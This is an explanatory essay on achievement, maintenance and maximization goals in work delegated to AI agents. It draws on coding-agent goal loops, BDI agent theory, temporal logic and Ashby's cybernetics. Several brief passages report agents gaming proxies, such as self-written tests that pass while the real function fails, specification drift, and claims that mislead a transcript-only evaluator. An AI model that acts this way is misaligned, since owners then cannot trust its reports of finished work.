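# Achievement, maintenance and maximization goals in work delegated to AI

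## What are achievement, maintenance and maximization goals?

A person who delegates work to an AI system has to give it a goal, which states what the system should bring about. Goals differ in when, if ever, they end. An *achievement goal* is to make a condition true once, after which the work is finished. A *maintenance goal* is to keep a condition true over a period or without end. A *maximization goal* is to make a quantity as large as possible, with no level that counts as enough.

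Software engineers drew this distinction well before language models existed, in requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system must do before anyone builds it. In a 2001 survey of the field, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, Axel van Lamsweerde sorted goals by the behavior they call for over time. "Achieve" goals require a property to hold in some future state. "Maintain" goals require it to hold in every future state, unless some other property lifts that requirement. "Optimize" goals favor behaviors that better serve a property with no clear-cut test of satisfaction. Agent theorists have versions of these definitions in formal logic, but the plain ones are enough for many purposes.

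### One shop, three instructions

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an AI agent to write the sales report for March, keep the checkout server available, and maximize revenue.

Producing the March report is an achievement goal. The agent may stop once the report exists and its figures are right, and it has failed if the report is missing, late or wrong. The owner can check the report once against the sales records, and the agent's work in April won't affect the quality of the March report.

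Keeping the checkout available is a maintenance goal, so the agent may stop only when the owner withdraws the task or the agreed period ends, even if the checkout is working. Failure can happen at any time and is a matter of degree, so the owner needs to say how much downtime is tolerable. The owner also needs a record over time rather than a single inspection, preferably from a source that keeps working when the server and the agent don't. A lack of reports from the agent is poor evidence that it is still running, because until the next outage, an agent that has crashed looks much the same as one with nothing to repair.

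The goal "maximize revenue" doesn't set an amount that would complete it. If the shop takes $50,000 in a month, $60,000 would have been better, and a higher figure better still. With no set amount, the goal doesn't define failure either, so the owner has to compare the takings with something outside it, such as last month's figure or a forecast. The owner also has to check how revenue rose, because the total doesn't show whether the increase came from better product photographs or from hiding the delivery charge until the last page.

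### Agents, stop conditions and proxies

Van Lamsweerde uses "agent" for any active part of a system that has a choice of behavior, whether a human, a device or software. The agents that matter most for current delegation are language-model agents, in which a language model works in a loop, using tools and receiving the results of its actions. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, describes a loop in which the software calls the model, carries out the file edits or commands in the model's output, and repeats these steps until the task is complete or the user cancels it.

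A loop needs a *stop condition*, the test for when an agent may end its work. In ordinary chat nobody has to write one down, because the model stops after each message and the user decides whether the job is done. A person who delegates a night's work won't be there to reply, so something else has to determine whether the job is done.

The replacement is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what is really wanted. The shop's owner wants customers to be able to pay. A program can send the checkout page a test request every minute and log the answer, but the page may load perfectly while every card payment fails. Revenue is a proxy too, since it includes sales that will later be refunded. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) gives the example of an agent that is confident a page is fast because it measured only on desktop, when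 the user cares about phones. In the forum post *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, one Codex user described tests that passed while the real function failed. The agent had written those tests itself, based on its own assumptions. This is a single complaint, but the mechanism is plausible.

The wording of a goal matters in delegated work because it has to settle details that people doing the work themselves could settle along the way. Someone writing their own sales report might notice halfway through that "sales" should exclude returns, and adjust. According to OpenAI, the goal text in Codex's goal mode serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, so anything missing from the text is missing from both the instructions and the test. Daniel Vaughan's *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* describes one result, "specification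 drift", in which the agent fills gaps in the goal with its own assumptions and gradually moves away from what the developer meant, though each step looks reasonable. Vaughan cites reports of runs lasting more than 15 hours, after which the developer had to reconstruct what had happened from the changed files.

Practitioners have mostly responded by writing the test first. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits independently arrived at the same habit while hunting for bugs, and they treat the prompt as a set of success criteria rather than instructions (*How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet*, 2026). OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* contrasts a weak goal, "Implement the plan in this Markdown file," with a strong one that asks Codex to port a software library, keep its public interface compatible, and use the original tests as the success check.

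Research on delegation puts the same weight on checking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats verifiability as a feature of the task itself. A mathematical proof can be checked automatically, so the delegator needs little trust in the worker, whereas open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive oversight. *DelegateEval* (2026) summarizes the paper's remedy as splitting a task until some available method can establish that each piece is complete. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) is stricter and counts an unverifiable outcome as a reason not to use an agent at all. Revenue is an awkward case for these rules because anyone can verify that the shop took $60,000, but nobody can verify that this was the most it could have taken.

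### How current products separate the kinds

Commercial software already has separate commands for two of the three kinds of goal. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (June 30, 2026), by the team behind the coding agent Claude Code, defines loops as agents repeating cycles of work until they meet a stop condition, and sorts loops by what starts and ends them. The last column of the table below adds the shop example.

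| Loop | What starts it | What ends it | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A user's prompt | The model judges that it has finished or needs more context | Draft the March report for the owner to read |
| Goal-based (`/goal`) | A prompt that states a condition | The condition holds, or the agent reaches a cap on turns | Work on the report until its totals match the sales ledger |
| Time-based (`/loop`, `/schedule`) | A time interval | The user cancels, or the work completes | Every five minutes, test the checkout and repair it if it fails |
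| Proactive | An event or a schedule, with no person present | Each task ends when it meets its goal; the routine runs until someone turns it off | Fix each bug that customers report, then reply to them |

A goal-based loop is almost purely an achievement goal. The time-based loop is closer to a maintenance goal, though Anthropic's example has an end condition. The agent checks a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) every five minutes, answers reviewers' comments and repairs failing tests until someone merges the change. This fits van Lamsweerde's definition of a maintenance goal, in which a property must be kept true unless some other condition ends the obligation. The proactive routine combines both kinds, since it is an ongoing maintenance goal made up of a series of achievement goals.

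A prompt on a timer only approximates a maintenance goal. If the checkout fails at 12:01 and recovers at 12:04, checks at 12:00 and 12:05 will both find it healthy. Claude can avoid the gaps between checks by starting a background script that passes on each new line of output. According to Anthropic's documentation, `/loop` runs only while Claude Code is open and idle, so the checks stop if the shop owner closes the laptop. The loop also expires after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten one can run. For work that must continue without the user's machine, Anthropic suggests scheduled tasks in the cloud.

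None of the four loops is made for maximization. Each has either a condition to satisfy or an off switch, and the vendors discourage more open-ended goals. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends a goal "bigger than one prompt but smaller than an open-ended backlog," with one objective and one stopping condition. An owner can still type "maximize revenue" after `/goal`, but no evidence could show that this condition had been met.

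### How `/goal` decides that work is done

In Claude Code the model that does the work does not decide when the goal is met. After each turn, Anthropic explains, the software sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second model, normally a small and fast one, which returns a verdict with a short reason:

- "Not yet met" starts another turn, and the working model receives the reason as guidance.
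- "Met" clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- "Impossible" means that the evaluator thinks the condition can never hold. The software clears the goal and records a failure. A report on March sales from a database that begins in April might earn this verdict.

The loop can also stop without a verdict. An error that only the user can fix, such as an exhausted credit balance, clears the goal. If the working model replies for several turns without using any tool, the software returns control to the user without clearing the goal.

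The evaluator sees only the conversation and can't run commands or open files. Suppose the condition is that the report's totals match the ledger. If the agent runs a comparison that shows a difference of zero, the evaluator can read that output. If the agent only writes that the totals match, the evaluator has to rely on that claim, and the conversation may not reveal it if the agent compared the wrong month. Anthropic therefore tells users to write conditions that Claude's output can demonstrate, with one measurable end state, a stated way of proving it, and any constraints on what must not change along the way. Osmani warns against mistaking this evaluator for a reviewer, because it looks for the stated rules in the transcript and doesn't judge whether the work is good. A user who wants a check that doesn't rely on the agent's account can attach a script that runs whenever the agent tries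 to stop.

OpenAI introduced a `/goal` command in Codex on April 30, 2026. Simon Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, wrote at release that Codex keeps looping until it evaluates the goal as complete or uses up its token budget. OpenAI writes that Codex stops when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition, and patleeman (2026), in *Codex /goal Implementation*, found a tool in the code that the working model itself uses to mark the goal complete. Only the user or the surrounding software can pause or resume a goal.

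Codex's judge can rerun the tests before it declares success, but it is judging its own work. Claude Code avoids this by using a judge that took no part in the work, though that judge can only rely on the transcript.

An agent can also stop before it reaches its goal. Luna Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)* gives the example of a goal to bring a checkout's response time below 120 milliseconds for 95% of requests. If the agent has cut the time from 180 to 130 milliseconds when the budget runs out, Codex records the goal as budget-limited, not complete.

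Codex handles ongoing work with automations, which wake the agent on a schedule. OpenAI's white paper contrasts an ordinary prompt, "Do this now," with an automation, "Keep checking this and move it forward when something changes." OpenAI's *Automations* recommends that a recurring prompt describe what to do each time the agent wakes, how to tell whether anything is worth reporting, and when to stop or ask for input. A one-off task needs only the last of these.

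### Borderline cases

If the shop wants a report every Monday instead of a single one for March, the goal is harder to classify. Each report is an achievement goal, but the arrangement as a whole has no end. The products support treating the work either way. jxnl.co's *Two kinds of scheduled work in Codex* (2026) distinguishes scheduled tasks, which open a new thread on every run, from scheduled messages, which return to the same thread. A morning summary suits a new thread because today's summary doesn't depend on yesterday's.

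Whether a recurring task is a maintenance goal probably depends on what the owner loses when a run fails. If staff need current figures, the goal is maintenance, and one late run fixes the lapse. If the accountant needs a report for every week, each missing report is a separate failure. Claude Code's `/loop` suits the first need better than the second because, when several runs come due while the agent is busy, it runs once afterwards and doesn't make up the rest.

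Setting a threshold on a quantity that could keep rising turns the work into an achievement goal. Anthropic's example asks Claude to get a homepage to 90 or above on Lighthouse, a tool that scores web pages out of 100, and to give up after five tries. A score of 90 meets the goal as fully as a score of 97. The goal doesn't cover what happens afterwards, so if a colleague adds a huge banner image a week later and the score drops to 70, the agent hasn't failed. An owner who wants the page to *stay* fast needs a maintenance goal with the same threshold. Until the score reaches 90, the agent is still optimizing a proxy and might delete the product photographs to get there, so the condition should include constraints.

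The third case is to minimize a cost without letting quality fall below a set minimum. The economist Herbert Simon used the example of the cheapest nutritionally adequate diet, which must provide minimum amounts of certain proteins, vitamins and minerals, and keep calories between two bounds. For the shop, the goal might be the lowest hosting bill that keeps the checkout responding within a second. This combines a maintenance goal, keeping the checkout fast enough, with a maximization goal, since minimizing the bill maximizes the savings.

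Simon's diet problem does have a natural end. With fixed prices and a fixed list of foods, a computer can find the cheapest adequate diet and prove that none is cheaper. The search can then stop because nothing better exists, not because the cost is low enough. The shop's version has no such end, because hosting prices and traffic keep changing. In both versions, anything the floor leaves out can be cut, so a diet problem that doesn't mention taste can return a diet nobody wants to eat.

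The same work can often be described as more than one kind of goal, and the choice is partly the owner's. "Keep the checkout available" can become "have no more than 43 minutes of downtime in April," which is about 99.9% availability and can be checked on May 1. It can also become "maximize uptime," which sets no clear limit on spending for spare servers. "Maximize revenue" can become "reach $60,000 this month" or "keep monthly revenue above $50,000." The agent might act the same way on the first day whichever version it is given, but its behavior will differ later, when the target is reached or when one more minute of uptime costs more than it earns.

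Whether a goal has an end also depends on the level at which it is described. Van Lamsweerde recommends asking "why" of a goal to find the larger goal behind it, and "how" to find the smaller ones that serve it. For example, an agent might repair a payment bug to keep the checkout available, which in turn serves revenue. If the agent's only goal is to repair the bug, it is done when the bug is gone, but if its goal is revenue, the repair is one step in work for which its instructions set no end.

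## How does agent theory define a goal to reach and a goal to keep?

Agent theorists wanted definitions of goals that a program could apply while it runs, whereas requirements engineers sort goals while they design a system. The theorists therefore also had to decide when a program may give up a goal. Most of their work concerns *BDI agents*, programs designed around beliefs, desires (or goals) and intentions. A belief is a statement the program stores about the world, such as how much charge a battery has. A goal is a condition the program should bring about. An intention is a goal the program has committed to, together with a plan for reaching it.

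### When an agent may give up

The design comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 theory of human planning. In his account, people have too little time to weigh every option at each moment, so they settle on partial plans and mostly stick to them. Someone who intends to visit a client on Friday has to work out how to get there and can't make other plans for that day. If the train doesn't run, they look for another way to make the visit.

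Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, formalize this sort of commitment in logic. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*. An agent has *p* as a persistent goal if it believes *p* is false now, wants *p* to be true later, and will keep wanting this until it believes either that *p* is true or that it never will be. An agent may also make a goal depend on a further condition and drop the goal when that condition no longer holds. For example, the shop's agent could keep its goal of writing the March report only as long as the owner still wants one.

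This definition covers only a goal to reach. The agent must start out believing that *p* is false, so "the checkout is available" can't be a persistent goal while the checkout is working, even though that is when the shop's owner wants someone to look after it.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated the dropping rule as something a designer can vary. They described three strategies:

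- A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded.
- A *single-minded* agent also gives up when it no longer believes that success is possible.
- An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention only as long as the outcome is still one of its goals.

Rao and Georgeff's single-minded rule is similar to Cohen and Levesque's but looser. It lets an agent quit once it stops believing the goal is possible, even if it is only unsure. Cohen and Levesque's rule makes an unsure agent carry on, because the agent must believe the goal is impossible before it can quit on those grounds.

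Rao and Georgeff also assumed that an agent never puts things off forever, so it eventually gives up every intention. From this they proved that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. Actual success follows only if the agent's beliefs are true, a condition they admit real agents often can't meet. The assumption also fits maintenance goals badly, because it forces the agent to drop them eventually. Rao and Georgeff noticed this and suggested applying the assumption only to intentions to act.

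Claude Code's `/goal` works much like a persistent goal. Its evaluator can return the verdicts "met" and "impossible," which correspond to the two beliefs that end a persistent goal. If the evaluator is unsure, the agent keeps working. Users can loosen this commitment by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns," which Anthropic recommends for limiting a run. Because the evaluator judges from a transcript, it can still conclude that a goal is met when it isn't.

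### Writing goals as formulas about time

Agent theorists borrowed linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, to describe goals that last. It treats a run of a system as an endless series of states, and a formula is true or false of the run from a given state onward. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) uses it to set out the common goal types side by side. The formulas below also use ¬ for "not," ∧ for "and," and → for "if … then."

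| Form | Plain reading | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| ◇p | Eventually *p*: it is true now or in some later state | The March report is finished |
| □p | Always *p*: it is true now and in every later state | The checkout is available |
| p U q | *p* until *q*: *q* comes true at some point, and *p* is true in every state before that | The sale price stays up until Monday |
| □(¬p → ◇p) | Whenever *p* is false, it becomes true again later | Every checkout outage ends |
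| ◇(p ∧ (q U r)) | At some point *p* is true, and from then on *q* stays true until *r* | The shop books a courier, who stays available until the parcel leaves |

The first form is an achievement goal and the second is a maintenance goal. "Always" is a strict standard, because one second of downtime makes □p false for the whole run and no repair can make it true again. An agent that aimed only to satisfy the formula would therefore have no reason to fix the server. In *Maintainability*, Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000) similarly considered control theory's notion of stability too strong for the maintenance goals of software agents, and they proposed a weaker one.

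Van Riemsdijk and colleagues offer the fourth form for an agent that fixes problems only after they occur. This form errs in the other direction, because it requires every outage to end but doesn't limit how long one may last. A checkout that is down for eleven months of each year satisfies it. A shop's owner would have to add a deadline for repairs, which none of the forms in the table contains.

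The usual definition of "*p* until *q*" also requires *q* to come true at some point. If the owner says to keep the checkout available until further notice and never gives notice, the agent fails even if the checkout is always available. Rao and Georgeff use a weaker "until" that is also satisfied if *p* stays true forever, which suits open-ended work better.

The combined form, "achieve and maintain," comes from *A unified interaction-aware goal framework* (Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk, 2010). The paper's example is a personal assistant program that books a meeting. Getting the meeting into everyone's calendar is an achievement goal, but calendars change, so the user also wants the participants to stay available until the meeting takes place. In symbols this is ◇(ms ∧ (pa U mo)), where *ms* means that the meeting is scheduled, *pa* that the participants are available, and *mo* that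 the meeting occurs.

A program can pursue a goal that combines achievement and maintenance without a new mechanism. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, show how to translate it into the two basic kinds. In the meeting example, if the agent doesn't yet believe that the meeting is scheduled and the participants are free, it sets the combined goal aside and adopts an achievement goal for both conditions. Once it believes both, it replaces the combined goal with a maintenance goal to keep the participants available until the meeting occurs. Their proof that the translation works assumes that this maintenance goal never lapses, so it doesn't cover the case that motivated the example, in which a participant drops out and forces a new date. To handle that case, an agent needs a procedure for noticing the lapse and acting on it.

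### The life cycle of a goal

*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) defines the states a goal can be in while the agent runs and the steps that take it from one state to another.

Every goal starts as *Pending*, which means the agent has noted it but is not acting on it. When the agent makes an achievement goal *Active*, it looks for a plan and carries it out. If the plan finishes and the success condition is still false, the agent has to find another plan.

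When a maintenance goal is activated, it enters *Monitoring*, a state that achievement goals never enter, in which the agent watches the condition and carries out no plan for it. If the condition fails, the goal becomes Active and the agent adopts an achievement goal to restore it, without deliberating about whether to respond. Once that succeeds, the maintenance goal returns to Monitoring, whereas an achievement goal would be finished. The agent therefore does all the work of maintenance through short achievement goals, much as a maintenance routine in Claude Code consists of one finished task after another.

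The agent can also stop working on a goal before it has succeeded or failed:

- To *drop* a goal is to discard it and its plans at once, with no clean-up.
- To *abort* a goal is to clean up first. A rover on Mars, for instance, might notify mission control that it is abandoning an experiment. If the agent has no plan under way for the goal, there is nothing to clean up and aborting amounts to dropping.
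- To *suspend* a goal is to halt its plans and keep the goal for later, usually with a note of the condition under which the agent should look at it again.

Resuming a goal is the hardest of these operations to get right, because the world may have changed since the goal was suspended. For example, a rover can't pick up a half-finished plan to drill a rock if it has since driven away. Harland and colleagues attach a resume procedure to each goal, which checks whether the old plans still make sense and starts afresh if they don't. A suspended maintenance goal can return to Monitoring if its condition holds, or the agent can start restoring the condition immediately if it doesn't. Yorke-Smith, Harland and colleagues later worked out these operations for plans as well as goals and tried them on a document workflow. Claude Code has a simple counterpart to suspension, in which the goal pauses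 with its condition intact when the user hits a usage limit.

The two kinds of goal also differ in whether the agent can fail to find a plan. Harland and colleagues have the agent drop an achievement goal if it can find no plan for it, since otherwise it might accumulate suspended goals that never become feasible. With a maintenance goal, the agent can't lack a plan at the top level, because its response to a failed condition, adopting the recovery goal, is fixed in advance. The recovery goal itself may turn out to be impossible.

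### A rover's battery

The main example in Harland and colleagues' paper is a Mars rover that must keep its battery at 10% or more. Their maintenance goal has six parts:

- a context in which it applies (the rover is online)
- the condition to keep (at least 10% charge)
- a recovery goal (reach 30%)
- a preventive goal (reach 60%)
- a success condition, which they set to "false" so that the goal never counts as finished
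- a failure condition (the battery breaks)

The recovery goal is for *reactive maintenance*, in which the agent restores a condition after it fails. The preventive goal is for *proactive maintenance*, in which the agent acts early to keep the condition from failing.

Suppose the rover has 25% charge and is about to drive to a rock, a trip that will use 18 percentage points. A reactive agent sees that 25% is above the threshold and sets off. Partway there, the charge falls to 9%. The maintenance goal becomes Active, and the agent adopts the recovery goal and has to find power from wherever it is. When the battery reaches 30%, the maintenance goal returns to Monitoring and the rover can drive on.

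A proactive agent predicts before leaving that it would arrive with 7% charge. The condition still holds, but the agent expects it to fail, which triggers the preventive goal. The rover charges to 60% where it is, then drives there and arrives with 42%.

Simon Duff, James Harland and John Thangarajah introduced this two-sided design in 2006. *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) re-ran Duff's reactive and proactive methods on the same kind of problem. A simulated rover moves around a 20-by-20 grid and has to visit up to 15 randomly chosen places. Each move uses one unit of its 40-unit battery, and the only charger is in the middle of the grid.

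The reactive rover headed for the charger whenever its charge fell to 20 units. That is about what it needs to return from the farthest corner, so the rule is always safe but usually sends the rover back earlier than necessary. A rover five cells from the charger, for example, turns back with 15 units to spare. The proactive rover estimated how much power its next visit would take and recharged first only if it would otherwise have had to interrupt the trip. Both rovers reached all their destinations, but the proactive one used less power on average over 100 runs.

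Wu and colleagues also tested their own scheduler, which simulates many possible orderings of the rover's actions before picking the next one. Proactive maintenance again used less power than reactive maintenance. But reactive maintenance with the new scheduler used less power than Duff's proactive method, especially when there were many places to visit. In this experiment, planning the trips well saved more power than predicting when the battery would run low. Prediction was also easier than it would be on real ground, because every move used exactly one unit of power. Slopes and sand would make the estimates less accurate, and the rover would need a larger reserve.

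Despite these savings, most earlier work on maintenance goals developed only the reactive form, according to Harland and colleagues. The main obstacle is probably predicting failures. An agent that reacts only has to test whether a condition is false now, but an agent that prevents failures needs a model of how its own plans and outside events will affect the condition, and a general-purpose platform can't supply one for every application. Harland and colleagues assume that some prediction mechanism exists, and in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* the agent's designer has to provide it. Wu and colleagues add that an agent that can't predict a failure reliably has to work reactively and set a more cautious threshold, such as 20% instead of zero.

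Reactive maintenance also suits the way BDI languages work. Programmers write plans with triggers, so they can write a rule such as "when the battery is low, go and charge" in one line, without a maintenance goal.

### Tying reactions to goals

That convenience has a drawback, which *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) addresses. A robot that goes to charge when its battery runs low serves the goal of keeping its charge above some level. The programmer has that goal in mind, but a typical BDI program records only the trigger and the response. Without a record of the goal, the program can't detect when the response has stopped being useful.

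Bordini and colleagues change the format of plans so that every plan must name a goal to achieve or maintain, and reactive rules may appear only inside such a plan. The rules apply only while the agent is pursuing the goal. A plan can also include a goal condition. At the start of each cycle, the agent discards any plan whose goal condition is already true, along with all its subordinate work.

Bordini and colleagues tested the format in two BDI languages, Jason and ASTRA. In the test program, one agent announces a task, collects bids from eleven others for up to four seconds, and awards a contract. In the new format, the rules for handling a bid belong to the goal of collecting bids. In ordinary Jason those rules are always in force, so the program wastes time on bids that arrive before it has finished announcing the task. The new version ran faster in both languages, and in Jason its running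 time grew in proportion to the number of simultaneous auctions. Bordini and colleagues caution that the speed gain in Jason may be specific to this program, and they put more weight on clearer code.

The change requires programmers to write down the standing maintenance goal behind a reaction. A low-battery rule inside the plan for one experiment would stop applying when the experiment ended, so it belongs under a goal that lasts as long as the rover does. But the new format doesn't make the agent better at prediction.

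### Why maximization doesn't fit

A BDI agent has no obvious way to hold the goal "maximize revenue." It could never drop the goal as achieved, because no amount of revenue counts as enough, or as impossible, because it can nearly always try for a little more. Temporal logic doesn't help because, as Dastani and colleagues explain, a formula serves as a goal by dividing all runs of the system into those that satisfy it and those that don't. A month with $60,000 in sales and a month with $90,000 both satisfy "eventually reach $50,000," and the formula doesn't rank one above the other. A programmer could write "eventually reach the highest possible revenue," but the agent would need that figure to recognize success.

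This follows partly from Bratman's starting point, that the purpose of an intention is to settle a question so that the agent can stop looking for something better. Yadav and Sardina (2012) note in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* that in BDI work, unlike in game theory, "rationality" means that an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions fit together reasonably.

BDI researchers have added numbers to goals, mostly to help an agent choose among them. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, observe that a goal in these systems is normally either complete or incomplete. They estimate how far along each goal is from the resources it has used and the effects it has produced, so that an agent can, for example, finish a nearly complete experiment before starting another. Other researchers give goals priorities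 or utilities for the same purpose. An earlier proposal by van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith measures how far the agent has satisfied a single goal, but it also sets a minimum level that counts as complete satisfaction, so the goal is still an achievement goal.

Harland and colleagues left out aims such as saving as many people as possible or taking as little time as possible from their theory of the goal life cycle. They classed these as system design requirements that engineers refine into precise goals before the agent runs.

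Requirements engineering has formal categories for such aims. KAOS, a method that van Lamsweerde helped to develop, has five types of goal. Two of them, *achieve* and *maintain*, correspond to ◇p and □p. Their negative counterparts are *cease*, which requires a condition to end at some point (◇¬p), and *avoid*, which requires it never to hold (□¬p). The shop might need to cease charging an old delivery fee and avoid charging any card twice. The fifth type, *optimize*, has no temporal formula. According to van Lamsweerde, achieve and cease goals generate system behavior, maintain and avoid goals restrict it, and optimize goals are used to compare alternatives.

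People normally make this comparison while designing the system. An engineer might have two designs for the shop's checkout that both take payments correctly and never charge twice, and use the goal of higher revenue to choose between them. In 2004, Emmanuel Letier and van Lamsweerde presented a quantitative method for estimating how far each design is likely to satisfy a goal. Once the engineer picks a design, the comparison ends, and the finished software gets goals that it can meet or keep, such as loading the payment page within a second.

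An owner who tells a running agent to maximize revenue skips this step. The agent has to generate the alternatives as well as compare them, and no engineer decides when it has searched long enough.

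## What does it take to keep a variable in range?

The formula for a maintenance goal defines what must stay true, but not what an agent needs to keep it true. Researchers took up that second question in the 1940s in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Cybernetics centers on the *regulator*, any system that acts to keep a variable within a chosen range despite disturbances. A thermostat is a regulator, and so is an agent that looks after a shop's checkout.

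### Feedback and its limits

Most regulators work by negative feedback. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes a loop in which a machine measures how far its last result was from the goal and chooses its next action to reduce that distance. James Watt's governor did this for the steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two spinning weights swing outward and partly close the steam valve. The engine slows, the weights drop, and the valve opens again.

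Wiener, in *Cybernetics*, introduces feedback with two patients whose feedback has failed. One can move his legs but has to watch them as he walks, and he falls if blindfolded. His legs no longer send back their position, so his eyes must serve as the sensor. The other patient reaches for a cigarette, swings his hand past it, then swings too far back. His loop has a sensor but corrects badly, like a poorly designed thermostat that makes a room alternately too hot and too cold. An agent running the shop's servers could overcorrect in the same way. If new servers take five minutes to start, the agent may see no improvement, add more, and then remove too many.

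In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described regulation in general terms. His simplest example is a water bath that must stay between 36 and 37°C. The temperature is an *essential variable*, one that must stay within limits if an organism is to live or a plant is to run properly. Disturbances such as a cold flask or a draught can push it out of range, and the regulator counters them. The bath has a *homeostatic goal*, a maintenance goal with a target range, where too much is as bad as too little. The shop's stock levels also have a target range, but there is no upper limit on how available its checkout should be.

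Ashby judged a regulator by how little of the disturbance gets through. Given a day's temperature records from two baths, he would buy the one whose record didn't show when someone had put in a cold flask. A regulator can block disturbances passively, as a tortoise's shell does, or actively counteract them, as a fencer does by parrying each thrust. The shop can use spare servers for passive protection and a repair agent for active counteraction.

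A thermostat controlling a water bath gets no information about a cold flask placed in the bath until the water starts to cool. The better it holds the temperature, the less information it gets about disturbances, so a regulator that works only from its own errors can't be perfect. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) contrasts this with a cow in an icy wind. The cow's skin senses the cold, and its body produces more heat before its blood cools.

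The cow maintains its variable proactively, while the thermostat does so reactively. Ashby pointed out that reacting to errors is often good enough when a variable gets worse gradually, because small errors provide the information that prevents large ones. A checkout page that is slowing down gives this kind of warning. But if its security certificate is about to expire, the page works perfectly until the moment it fails, so the agent has to watch the cause of the failure, which is the expiry date.

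### The homeostat

These regulators all work only if someone has connected them correctly. Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could find a working set of connections by itself. It had four units, each with a pivoting magnet, and the position of each magnet affected the others through electric currents. Each time a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the center, a switch changed the wiring to another setting, more or less at random, until the magnets settled.

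In *Design for a Brain*, his book about the homeostat, Ashby describes reversing a connection in one unit so that its corrections made matters worse. The machine's first new setting happened to work. After he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth held. Ashby wrote that an ordinary autopilot with its controls connected backwards would keep rolling the plane further over, whereas a homeostat would do so only until the growing error triggered a change of setting.

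In another test, Ashby joined two of the homeostat's magnets with a glass fiber. The homeostat found a stable setting, but it became unstable again when he removed the fiber, because the setting depended on the fiber. An agent that repairs a server by trial and error could also find a fix that works only while some temporary condition lasts.

Blind trial also requires the search to begin before the essential variables reach their fatal limits, as Ashby noted when he applied the idea to animals. Three bad settings in a row can leave a magnet undamaged, but they might ruin a shop's payment records.

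### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's best-known result sets a limit on how well any regulator can do. He presents it as a game in which one player picks a disturbance, and the other sees it and then picks a response. A table gives the outcome of each combination. He assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same.

Suppose the shop's checkout can suffer 12 kinds of fault, and its agent has three responses: restart the server, undo the latest release, or switch to a backup payment provider. Suppose also that no response produces the same outcome for two different faults. The agent can then bring at most three faults to the same outcome, so the 12 faults lead to at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes. If one of these is a working checkout, at least nine kinds of fault still end without one.

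In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r/c* outcomes. Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities *variety*, and usually measured it in bits, the logarithm to base 2, which turns the division into subtraction. Twelve faults have a variety of 3.58 bits and three responses 1.58 bits, leaving at least 2 bits, which is four outcomes again. To reduce the outcomes further, a regulator needs more variety in its responses, so it must have enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. This is the law of *requisite variety*.

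A second form of the law uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and takes account of how often each possibility occurs. The assumption becomes that, once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Writing *D* for the disturbance, *R* for the response and *E* for the outcome, the law is

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

where H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response when the disturbance is known. The proof is short. The joint uncertainty of *D* and *R* can be written either as H(D) + H(R|D) or as H(R) + H(D|R). By assumption H(D|R) is no greater than H(E|R), which in turn is never greater than H(E). So H(D) + H(R|D) can't exceed H(R) + H(E), and rearranging gives the law.

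Suppose the 12 faults are equally likely and the agent uses its three responses equally often. If it always answers the same fault in the same way, H(R|D) is zero and the minimum is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits. If it picks a response at random, H(R|D) is 1.58 bits and the minimum is 3.58 bits, the same as if it had only one response.

Ashby stressed that no invention can overturn the law, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table, not the properties of machines. But its assumption is usually false for a real checkout, since a restart cures many different faults. Ashby therefore gave a more general version. If up to *k* disturbances can share an outcome under the same response, the minimum number of outcomes is divided by *k*, or falls by log *k* on a logarithmic scale. If each of the agent's three responses can cure four faults, the minimum is 12/(4 × 3) = 1 outcome, and the agent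 can keep the checkout working through all 12 faults, provided at least one response cures each fault.

In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. An agent with few responses can still regulate well, so the number of commands it can run is a weak guide to how much it can handle.

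The law also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A checkout that is permanently down has only one outcome, so its entropy is zero. Ashby added a separate requirement that the range a regulator maintains be the desired one.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

In their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby proved something much narrower than the slogan its title has become. People apply the slogan to both brains and AI systems. For example, *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) recasts it as a tool for designing AI that has a compressed internal representation of its environment.

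In this setup, a system is in one of several states with fixed probabilities, and the regulator picks each response with a probability that depends on the state. The state and the response together determine the outcome. The best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

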